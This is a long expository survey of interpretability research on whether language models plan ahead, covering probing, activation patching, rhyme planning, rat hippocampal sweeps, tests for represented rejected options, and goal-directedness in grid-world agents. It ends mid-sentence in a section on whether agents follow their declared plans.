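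The model may still not use that information. A story set on a farm makes a cow likely, so the probe may only be detecting the farm, and the model may choose the cow only when it reaches that word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but the task requires no planning.

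To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers need to intervene by deliberately changing the activations. They can suppress a pattern, strengthen it, or copy activations from one prompt into another, which is called patching. If the pattern determines the animal, changing "cow" to "fox" in the activations should put a fox in the story. The story has to change as predicted, because careless changes to a network can disrupt its output in many ways.

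Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if the model's representation of a later word has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas" and use that representation later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the word "an" is correct only because "accountant" follows it.

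### Stored for later or left behind

An early study, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion weights. The study used the activations for a single token to predict tokens beyond the next one. At some layers, these predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48 per cent of the time.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a model could come to hold information that helps predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the next token and stores it for later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later too. For example, a model that recognises a baking recipe can use that fact to predict the next word, and the same fact makes "oven" easier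 to predict twenty words later.

To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In ordinary training, an error on a later token can also adjust the calculations made at earlier tokens. They removed that signal, so training adjusted each calculation only to improve the prediction at its own position. A model trained in this "myopic" way can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter for the task.

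They first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each step, a small network receives a random number x and a switch that is either on or off:

> switch off: the answer is the current x
>
> switch on: the answer is sin(10 × x) added up over the previous ten values of x

The network has only two layers, so computing ten sines at once is hard. It does much better if it computes each number's sine when the number arrives and stores the result. Networks with ordinary training did this, and their error was below 0.1. The myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

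In the most extreme version, the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, so the chance that a given sine would be needed in the next ten steps was 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10 per cent. The ordinary network still did far better than the myopic one. It was clearly anticipating later steps, but in a fixed way. The switch is random, so the network can't predict whether it will need a particular sine. It prepares anyway because doing so helped on average during training.

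Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching on ordinary language in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a more noticeable amount in the larger Pythia 2.8B. A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It reports that the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less than others to predictions up to five tokens ahead. But these results are averages over ordinary text, much of which needs no preparation, so a model that pre-caches only in the few places where it helps could still produce them.

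### Information about a whole response

Five tokens is a short distance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked whether a model's activations contain information about its entire response before it writes the first word. They trained probes to predict six things:

- how long the response would be
- how many steps a mathematical solution would take
- which animal would appear in a story
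- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would judge a statement correctly after discussing it

The probes did better than chance on all six. They also worked, though less accurately, when the researchers trained them on one collection of prompts and tested them on another. The probes estimated response length much better than the models themselves did when asked.

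The type of request explains some of this success. Explaining how the oceans affect the climate usually takes a longer answer than naming the capital of France, so a probe could predict length from what the user asks for. Likewise, a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may be detecting how hard the question is. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences the response.

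Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. They first repeated the probing experiment with Llama-3-8B, one of the original models, and got similarly good predictions. Then they paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied one prompt's last-token activations at every layer into the other. If those activations had determined the animal, the second story should have featured the first story's animal. In every model they tested, this happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

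The test doesn't quite rule out an early choice, because the model could still draw on the rest of its original prompt, where it may have stored the same information. But the stories gave little sign of preparation. In one, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and the words before "fox" would suit a kitten or a squirrel just as well.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a better place to look for planning, because the last word of a line has to both rhyme and make sense after the words before it. A model could improvise until the end of the line and then look for a rhyme that fits, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

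In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised the rhyme, and they traced its calculation backwards from "rabbit".

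The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "it" had activated features for words with that ending, and these had activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The presence of two candidates doesn't show that the model compared them, which needs a separate test.

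The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit", about hunger being a powerful habit. When they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green". Making the same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

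In the original line, the "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable by strengthening features that respond to comparisons. So the planned word affected the words before it, as backward planning requires.

To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of them. One poem began with a silver moon and originally continued with a peaceful night. With "green" added, its second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to the new ending.

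The 70 per cent figure counts only line endings and doesn't measure how often the rest of the line fit them. Some of the published examples fit only loosely. After the intervention, a poem about a chatbot described it as trying to be "helpful and green". Another line ended in "hare" after the researchers added "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan its rhymes.

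The tools miss a good deal because the researchers traced the calculation through an approximate copy of the model. They replaced one of the model's two main kinds of component with a trained substitute, which uses 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. For each prompt, they left the other kind, which moves information between tokens, as it was. Where the copy's activations differed from the original's, they added a correction that they could not interpret. They then removed the less important connections and grouped similar features by hand.

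Lindsey and colleagues say this procedure gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from the successes. The diagrams are therefore hypotheses, and the interventions are stronger evidence because the researchers ran them on the original model and looked at what it wrote.

### Other models and other tasks

Later studies tested whether other models also do this. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well, but it produced the rhyme in a different way. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the last word, and suppressing them earlier left the line unchanged.

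The same small model did appear to plan in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The code needed a comma after the list's name, then an instruction ending in 1, the number that refers to the second element. A feature for that 1 was already active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Across 60 problems it could solve, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

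Hanna and Ameisen studied how such preparation changes with model size. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on sentences like the one about the accountant. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in smaller models helped correct their mistakes. These interventions made almost no difference when the right word was "a", perhaps because "a" is far more common and the models write it by default.

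One objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and so have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write "there is" or "there are" before the number of dogs remaining. "Is 1" is hardly a familiar unit, but the larger models still chose the right verb. The smaller models could often work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

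Even the 14-billion-weight model showed little backward planning on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the original rhyme sound with those for another. The larger models ended the line on the new sound up to about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes. The replacement also changed words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The model seemed to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, and to retrieve the sound from the first line only after detecting that the end was near.

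Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" after testing 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines ending in one sound and on lines ending in the other. Adding this difference at a single token near the end of the first line usually changed the rhyme in the second.

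To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no rhyme to match. If it still chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have been leading to that sound. All the models did this.

| Study | Models | Did changing the planned word or sound change the ending? | Did the earlier words lead towards it? |
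|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in 70% of cases | Yes, in the published examples |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Only just before the last word | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | Up to about 40% of the time | Little sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Yes, though less in the weakest | More often than chance in all |

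The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because what a result means depends on where researchers intervene. In all 23 models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by altering the activations at the last word of the first line. But a model that improvises also uses that word to find the right sound. Changing the activations there is a little like changing the word itself, so a new rhyme doesn't show that the model had already chosen one. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

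In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes to read the upcoming rhyme at the line boundary in three families of models, and this was easier in larger models. When they patched the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. This is the clearest example so far of information that researchers can read from a model's activations but that most of the models tested don't use.

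The test with the deleted line is harder to dismiss, but its result may partly reflect subject matter. First lines that end in "light" or "bright" are often about light and darkness, so a second line on the same subject could lead to "night" without any plan to rhyme. Researchers could check this by comparing first lines on the same subject that end in different sounds.

Maar and colleagues also found that their models used different components for different tasks. In Gemma2 9B, two components that carry information from earlier tokens accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect in four couplets. They contributed little when the model produced "a" or "an" before the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with those that most reduce their errors in training. Neither study found a general planner that the model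 uses for every task.

### Plans that change along the way

If models learn to consider whole sequences, it is puzzling that probes usually find information about only the next few tokens. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that a model does form a longer plan but soon revises it. They describe the choice of a continuation with Bayes' rule:

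> P(continuation | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | continuation) × P(continuation)

The first factor on the right measures how well the continuation accounts for the prompt, and the second measures how common such continuations are in that kind of text. Yan and colleagues argue that text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model, which gives the first factor less influence, so the model begins with something typical of the genre. As the model's own words fill the context, the text becomes more familiar, the prompt has more influence, and the plan changes. A probe that reads the early plan will then predict later words badly.

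In their first experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. They repeated this from 69 starting heights and tried to predict later guesses from earlier activations. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three guesses, predictions improved as the list grew longer. By the end of the list, the activations accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

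Yan and colleagues interpret the improvement as a plan becoming stable. A simpler possible explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The models always wrote their most probable token, which can make a model repeat the same items in a loop, and a loop is as predictable as the even numbers. The analysis also fitted thousands of activation values to only 69 sequences, and the paper describes no test on sequences left out of the fitting. Since the researchers didn't intervene on the activations, the experiment can't show that the models used the information in them.

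The second experiment measured only outputs. The models received 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and had to continue the list with 64 more. They then started again with only their own 64 numbers as examples. If unfamiliar text causes the false start, the first new number should be closer to the average in the second run.

Llama's first number was sometimes closer to the true average after its own examples than after random ones. With a true average of 10, its first number averaged −1.9 after the random examples and 9.4 after its own. It improved similarly for averages of 50 and 0, but for 30 and −30 it moved significantly further from the true average. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant. The models usually started with a bias and then corrected it, as the theory predicts, but the evidence that their own text reduces the bias is weak.

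Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether ordinary prose follows the same pattern. Their idea still matters for anyone who uses probes, because a model could make a real plan, act on it for a while and then replace it. Researchers would have to intervene at several points in the response to distinguish an abandoned plan from one that never existed.

### From a rhyme to an environment

The rhyme study provides good evidence that one model represented a word in advance and wrote towards it. Planning its own text is much easier for a model than planning in an environment. The model can write any word, and adding "like a" to a line simply produces the same line with "like a" at the end. An agent that runs a command has to predict what a database or file system will do, and it may be wrong.

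Preparing a rhyme may also be a trained routine. Training data contain many couplets, and a model that represents likely rhymes early can better predict the rest of the line. Training could therefore build a procedure that activates a few rhyming words at every line break and favours phrases that often precede them. The model would then be using a well-practised procedure to write a new line. This explanation fits the finding that models prepare for some common patterns and not others.

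Some evidence comes from tasks closer to planning a route. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained either on artificial grammars or on finding paths. The calculations before the first output mostly concerned the next few tokens in the grammar task, but contained comparatively more information about later steps in the path task. However, these models had trained on finding paths, so the task was not new to them, and the measurement doesn't show whether they used the information.

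A more direct test would combine an intervention with a change in the rules. Suppose an agent's instructions include the rule described earlier, that copying a record locks the original, so the agent has to drop its habit of copying first. Researchers would look for a representation of the locked record as the agent chooses between copying and moving. It would have to represent a future state of the database, because detecting the word "lock" in the instructions would be no better evidence of planning than detecting the farm in the story.

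If the agent is planning, suppressing its representation that copying locks the original should make it go back to copying first. In a second version, where copying leaves the original unlocked, adding that representation should make the agent move the record first, although nothing in its instructions requires this. Random changes of the same strength should have neither effect. The researchers would then repeat the test with other rules, such as one under which copying deletes the original or changes its number. If the same internal process represented each new consequence and changed the agent's choice accordingly, a routine specific to locks could not explain the result.

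A reasoning model might work out the consequence in its written steps and then follow them, in which case changing the activations at the moment of choice might have little effect. Researchers could therefore run the test with and without written reasoning. When the model reasons in writing, they could edit those steps as well as the activations.

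## Whether a model represents the options it does not choose

A planner that compares two options by their consequences has to work out what each would lead to, including the one it rejects. A trained routine can pick an option without any information about the alternative. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the rejected option in a model's activations, an idea that comes from research on rats.

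### Sweeps at a maze junction

The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can estimate where a rat is from its brain activity. *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (Johnson and Redish, 2007) reported that as rats chose between paths at T-shaped junctions in mazes, the estimated position moved ahead of the rat's body, first down one path and then down the other. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) later reported activity that alternated constantly between two upcoming paths, at about eight cycles a second.

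Rats often pause at a junction and turn their heads from side to side, but this alone doesn't establish that they imagine each path and compare them. *The hippocampus and exploration* proposes that sweeps, in which hippocampal activity represents positions ahead of the animal, should occur where the animal can't decide what to do from familiarity alone.

But Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found sweeps where there was no junction. Their 16 rats were looking for scattered food in an open arena. The sweeps pointed alternately about 24 degrees to the left and right of the rat's head. They extended into places the rats had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during REM sleep.

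A pattern like this can look like planning when the rat is in a maze. In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) simulated a signal that pointed 20 degrees left, then 20 degrees right, regardless of the maze's walls. They decoded the resulting activity with a method that could output only positions inside the maze, and the decoded positions swept down the left and right arms in turn. In recordings from real rats, they found the same alternation on return trips and at corners where the rat could turn only one way. They also note that the sweeps in Kay and colleagues' study did not predict which path the rat took.

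Other evidence does connect sweeps with planning. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* reports that sweeps in a different maze pointed towards remembered goals whichever way the rat was facing or moving, and that the goal affected the sweeps more strongly before correct choices. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) reports that rats with damage to the hippocampus chose less accurately when the location of a reward kept changing. Such damage also impairs memory, so this result doesn't show that the rats needed the sweeps.

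Even if the sweeps in rats turn out to be planning, similar information in a language model would be weaker evidence of planning. When a model solves a maze in text, the prompt describes every path, so the model's activations may contain traces of the rejected path for that reason alone. The sweeps also follow one another in time, and the order of a model's layers is not comparable to that sequence.

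Finding a representation of the rejected path inside a model also wouldn't show that the model had just searched that path. It would be evidence that the model has more than cached values, but the model could have a successor representation, which stores predictions about both paths in advance.

### Information about an unused route

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measured how far ahead small models prepare and tested whether they are "branch-aware", meaning that they keep information about correct answers they don't give. The researchers trained models with the same design as the smallest GPT-3 on 16 million path-finding problems. Each prompt lists pairs of connected nodes in random order, and the model has to write a route from node 1 to node 2.

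Every problem has two correct routes from node 1 to node 2, such as 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2, and decoys of the same length that start at node 1 but don't reach node 2. No two of these routes share an intermediate node, and the software shuffles the node labels for each problem. If the model answers 1–9–5–2, the experiment tests whether its activations contained more information about 1–3–7–2 than about a decoy.

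A probe could blur the answer, because a powerful enough probe might learn to solve part of the maze itself. The researchers used mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

> I(A; B) = the sum, over all values a and b, of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often the two values occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs at all. If two fair coins are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is one bit if the coins always match, and about 0.19 bits if they match three quarters of the time.

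The set of activations for a short problem averages about 590,000 numbers, so the researchers could not count how often each exact set occurs. Instead, they trained a network to compress each set into one of 256 codes from which it could roughly rebuild the original. They gave this network no information about routes, so its training did not reward working them out. Using only problems that the model solved, they then counted how often each code occurred with each route. They divided the information the codes carried about the unused correct route by the information they carried about a decoy.

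| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: problems solved | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations contained no more information about the unused route than about a decoy. All four ratios were higher, so the researchers concluded that the models preserved information about correct routes they didn't take. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead had no consistent effect on the ratio, lowering it on short routes and raising it on long ones.

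The fall from 7.60 to 1.45 is harder to interpret. Long routes have four nodes between the ends instead of two, which makes the problems harder, but the researchers also measured short and long routes differently. They compressed each short route into a single code, whereas for long routes they measured the information about each node separately and took the average. Some of the fall may come from this difference in measurement.

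### Four contrasts and a failed probe

In *Before the Choice*, a single-author preprint, Sion asks what evidence would show that a model represents an option it rejects. Sion separates three claims: that information about a possible future is present, that the model constructed it, and that it influenced the choice. Four experimental contrasts test these claims.

| Contrast | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports |
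|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes the rejected path while keeping the choice and as much else as possible the same | The signal depends on the rejected path |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compares the probe with decoders that receive only the prompt, the choice or the candidate labels | These simpler decoders don't explain the signal |
| Prospective computation | Makes the task require more or less search and looks for matching changes inside the model | The changes fit a particular way of computing |
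| Causal intervention | Alters the representation of a possible future | That representation contributes to the choice |

Sion's own experiments concern the first two. Each uses small invented worlds in which the model chooses between actions A and B. In a simplified example, A leads to K and then M, while B leads to P and then Q. Each branch continues to a reward, and the model replies with one letter. Three models, including two with about 32 billion weights, did too poorly on the simplest worlds for the experiment to be meaningful. Google's Gemma-4-31B solved all 60 two-step problems and 48 of 60 four-step problems in a separate check.

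The probe had to find the second state on the branch that Gemma rejected (Q in the example). Sion had first chosen the last state on that branch as the target, but in all 300 pilot worlds that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it by comparing numbers.

For each world, the probe took Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer and predicted one of six labels. Sion tested it on pairs of worlds that had the same best choice but differed in the rejected branch, and counted a success only when the probe labeled both worlds correctly. Independent random guesses would have a success rate of 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.028.

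Sion fixed the probe and the success criterion in advance and opened the test data once. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline with no access to activations, which used seven features of the text and Gemma's choice, succeeded on 19.5%. The probe had to beat four baselines, but it clearly beat only one.

This result could mean that Gemma had no accessible information about the rejected branch, or that the probe worked poorly. Follow-up work on the development data suggested that the probe was the problem. Simple decoders could read Gemma's choice from its activations almost perfectly, and could also read the gap between the rewards. But the original probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named directly. It represented each label by the vector that Gemma assigns to it before processing any context, and that vector contains no information about the label's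 place in the world.

### Finding the answer by elimination

Sion replaced those vectors with "keys", the activations recorded where Gemma reads each label in the prompt. The new probe found the rejected state in both worlds of a pair about 69 per cent of the time. This appeared to be strong evidence that Gemma represented the path it hadn't chosen.

But each world had only two second states, M on the chosen branch and Q on the rejected one, so a decoder that detects M as part of the chosen path can identify Q by elimination. Sion built such a decoder, and it succeeded on 82 per cent of pairs, more than the probe did. The probe's success could therefore have come entirely from information about the path Gemma took.

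The chosen state always determined the answer, so more data would not have helped. Sion had prepared another preregistered test but suspended it and changed the task.

### Matched worlds

In the repaired task, the rejected branch forks, with B leading to P and P leading to both Q and S. In one world, Q leads to a reward and S to a dead end, and in the matched world they are swapped. A is still the best choice in both worlds, and each label appears equally often in both prompts. The probe has to predict whether Q or S leads to the reward, and eliminating the states on the chosen branch no longer gives the answer.

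The keys needed more care because a key could contain the answer. If the statement that Q leads towards the reward comes before the label Q, Gemma's activations at that label may record that fact. A model's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so Sion put the rules that differed after the labels used for the keys. A check of 1,000 pairs confirmed that the keys were identical bit for bit.

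Suppose a decoder receives only Gemma's choice, the labels and these keys. All of them are the same in both worlds, so the decoder has to give the same answer in both. The correct answer is Q in the first world and S in the second, so the decoder can be right in at most one. Its accuracy over matched pairs therefore can't exceed 0.5, and adding random guesses can't raise its expected accuracy above that.

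An accuracy clearly above 0.5 would have to come from the remaining input, the activations just before the answer. It would still not show that Gemma had traced the rejected path forwards, because Gemma might have stored the rule that differs between the two prompts or worked backwards from the reward.

Sion also had to correct the statistics. The original plan counted a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds, and assumed that guessing would succeed in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of pairs. That figure holds only if the two guesses are independent. The correct answers are always opposite, so a probe that tends to give opposite answers will often get both right or both wrong.

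| How a decoder with no useful information answers | Both worlds right | Accuracy counted world by world |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each world | 25% | 50% |
| Always the same in both | 0% | 50% |
| Always opposite, in a random order | 50% | 50% |

The last kind of decoder might react to a detail that differs between the prompts without having any information about what that detail means. Sion simulated decoders of this kind, and every simulation counted as a discovery under the original rule. The corrected method measures accuracy world by world and compares it with 0.5.

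The test also treats each family of related worlds as a unit, since results within a family are not independent. To estimate how large a difference chance could produce, it repeatedly and randomly reverses the sign of each family's average deviation from 0.5. In simulations with no real signal, this method gave false positives just under 2.5 per cent of the time, as intended. Sion made the correction before collecting activations for the new task.

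### What the repaired probe found

A probe's null result is informative only if the probe can detect information that is present. In the first run, the probe's accuracy was 0.479 for the rejected branch, but it also did badly on a control task, which was to pick the first state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates. Its accuracy there was 0.399, well below the required 0.80, so Sion classed the run as inconclusive.

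For the second run, Sion added training data and chose the layer by how well the probe did on the control task, without looking at the probe's results for the rejected branch. The table gives results on families of worlds that the probe was not trained on.

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the first state on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 |
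| Control: which path continues on the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 |
| Which path continues on the rejected branch, with identical keys | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 |
| The same, when the keys could differ | 0.703 | 0.648 to 0.758 |

The probe passed both controls but didn't detect the continuation of the rejected branch when the keys were identical. A probe with no information about that continuation would do at least this well about 18 per cent of the time (p = 0.18).

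When the changed rules came before the labels, accuracy rose to 0.703. Gemma could then record what each label led to as it read the prompt, which is closer to reading comprehension than to considering an option before a choice. A decoder that used only the keys scored 0.445, and the best of three simpler controls scored 0.517, so the probe seems to have needed both the keys and the activations before the answer. Sion made this comparison after seeing the results and didn't check how well the controls could learn from these particular worlds.

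Another comparison suggests that Gemma keeps more information about the path it takes than about the paths it does not take. The probe scored 0.712 on the chosen branch with identical keys. But this result comes from only 26 families, which Sion selected afterwards, so a new experiment is needed to test it.

### Does branch awareness survive the elimination objection?

The path-finding result is stronger evidence than the result from Sion's second probe. If the small model's activations recorded only the route it took, that record would rule out a few nodes for the unused correct route, since no two routes share an intermediate node. But it would rule out the same nodes for the decoys. The activations should then contain about as much information about the unused route as about the decoys, giving a ratio close to 1, so elimination doesn't explain a ratio of 7.60.

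However, a model could use a different shortcut. The goal, node 2, never has side branches, so it appears in exactly two of the pairs in each prompt. In the example these are 5–2 and 7–2, which contain the last node before the goal on each correct route. A model that identified the goal's neighbors would have information about both correct routes and none about the decoys, without having followed any route.

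This would reveal one of the two intermediate nodes on a short route but only one of four on a long one, which fits the lower ratio for long routes. It also fits the paper's finding that, on short problems, the activations before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might, but it may have taken only the first step back.

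Training may also have rewarded the models for treating both routes as likely. Any valid route could be the training answer, so a model predicts best if it assigns probability to both until it commits to one. The unused route could then be the second most likely prediction for the next few tokens. Both routes were also equally good, so the model did not need to compare their outcomes, as a planner must to reject an option because it is worse.

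Matched problems could test the first of these explanations. Suppose the unused correct route is 1–3–7–2 and a decoy is 1–4–8–6. In the matched version, 3 and 4 swap places, so the correct route becomes 1–4–7–2 and the decoy becomes 1–3–8–6. The nodes next to the goal stay the same, so if the activations before the answer contained more information about 4 and less about 3 in the matched version, the model must have connected at least one more step. The experimenters would use only pairs in which the model gives the same answer both times.

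### What one null result can show

Sion warns against reading the 0.521 result as evidence that Gemma doesn't represent the rejected path. The interval runs up to 0.557, so a small advantage remains possible. If the true advantage were 0.02, a new test with about 600 families would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting it, and Sion decided not to run one.

The result is also limited to one probe reading one layer at one token. Sion selected that layer because it was good for identifying a state on the chosen branch, which prevented a search for a favourable result. But information about the rejected branch could be in another layer or at an earlier token. Gemma chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the worlds, and the analysis left those out. Gemma also had to answer at once with a single letter, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning might discuss both branches in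 the text.

Even if a perfect probe found nothing about the rejected branch, that would not show that Gemma follows a routine. Gemma could have located the highest reward in the prompt and traced the path back from it to action A. It would then have chosen A because of where A leads, which counts as planning here, without working out where B leads. This would also explain why the probe could decode the continuation of the chosen branch but not that of the rejected one.

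A null result would be more informative in a task where the branch with the highest reward isn't always the best choice. Suppose branch A is worth 6 and branch B ends in a reward of 8, but some states carry a penalty. In one world the path to the 8 runs through Q, which subtracts 3, and in the matched world it runs through S, which subtracts 5. B is then worth 5 or 3, so A is the right choice in both. In other worlds the penalties are small enough to make B better. A model that chose well in all these worlds would have to account for the penalties on B, even when it rejected B. If a sensitive probe still found no information about them at any layer or token, that would be a reason to doubt the probe's assumptions about how the model stores such information.

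## How agents plan over long tasks

Gemma's task ended when it answered with a letter. An agent on a long task makes many choices, sees the result of each and can change course. Its record has much more behaviour to study, but the agent also has more ways to succeed without looking far ahead, because it can make a lot of progress by reacting sensibly to each result.

### A map, a goal and a useless key

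Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the actions and activations of one agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and moved through a square grid towards a goal, one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid as text. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

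The agent's steps were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67 per cent of its steps were optimal in the densest mazes. The researchers also reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no statistically significant change.

That result rules out a habit such as favouring moves to the right, but not the routine "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way", which works equally well in a rotated grid. This routine never fails on an open floor but often fails in a maze, where the shortest route may first lead away from the goal. The agent's scores fit that pattern, though mazes are also harder for an agent that plans.

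In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of these runs and in 76 per cent of matched runs without a key, a difference that could be due to chance.

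Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. If so, a trained routine conflicted with the goal in the prompt, and in most runs without a door the model followed the goal.

The researchers also trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. Given a cell's coordinates, the best probe identified what was there about 70 per cent of the time. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at locating walls. Of the steps that were mistakes in the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the decoded map, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many mistakes to an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But with only four possible moves, some mistakes will be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Repeating the calculation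 with maps decoded from other grids would show how often this happens.

Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the model's written reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the first five 7.3 per cent of the time. Using activations from after the reasoning, it was more accurate on the first move (66.5 per cent) but less accurate on sequences of five or more. Random guessing would get five moves correct only 0.1 per cent of the time, but a probe could beat that rate without detecting a plan. Routes often continue in one direction, so a probe that had detected only that the goal was far to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct.

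Interventions didn't establish whether the model used the map and the plan. Patching changed the agent's moves only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Patching the grid's tokens at every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so the map and the plan may be readable without guiding the agent.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

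Many agents write a plan before they act, so researchers can also compare the plan with what the agent does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, did this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were household chores in a simulation called ALFWorld, repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified, and two collections of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. The model first chose one of four planning modes:

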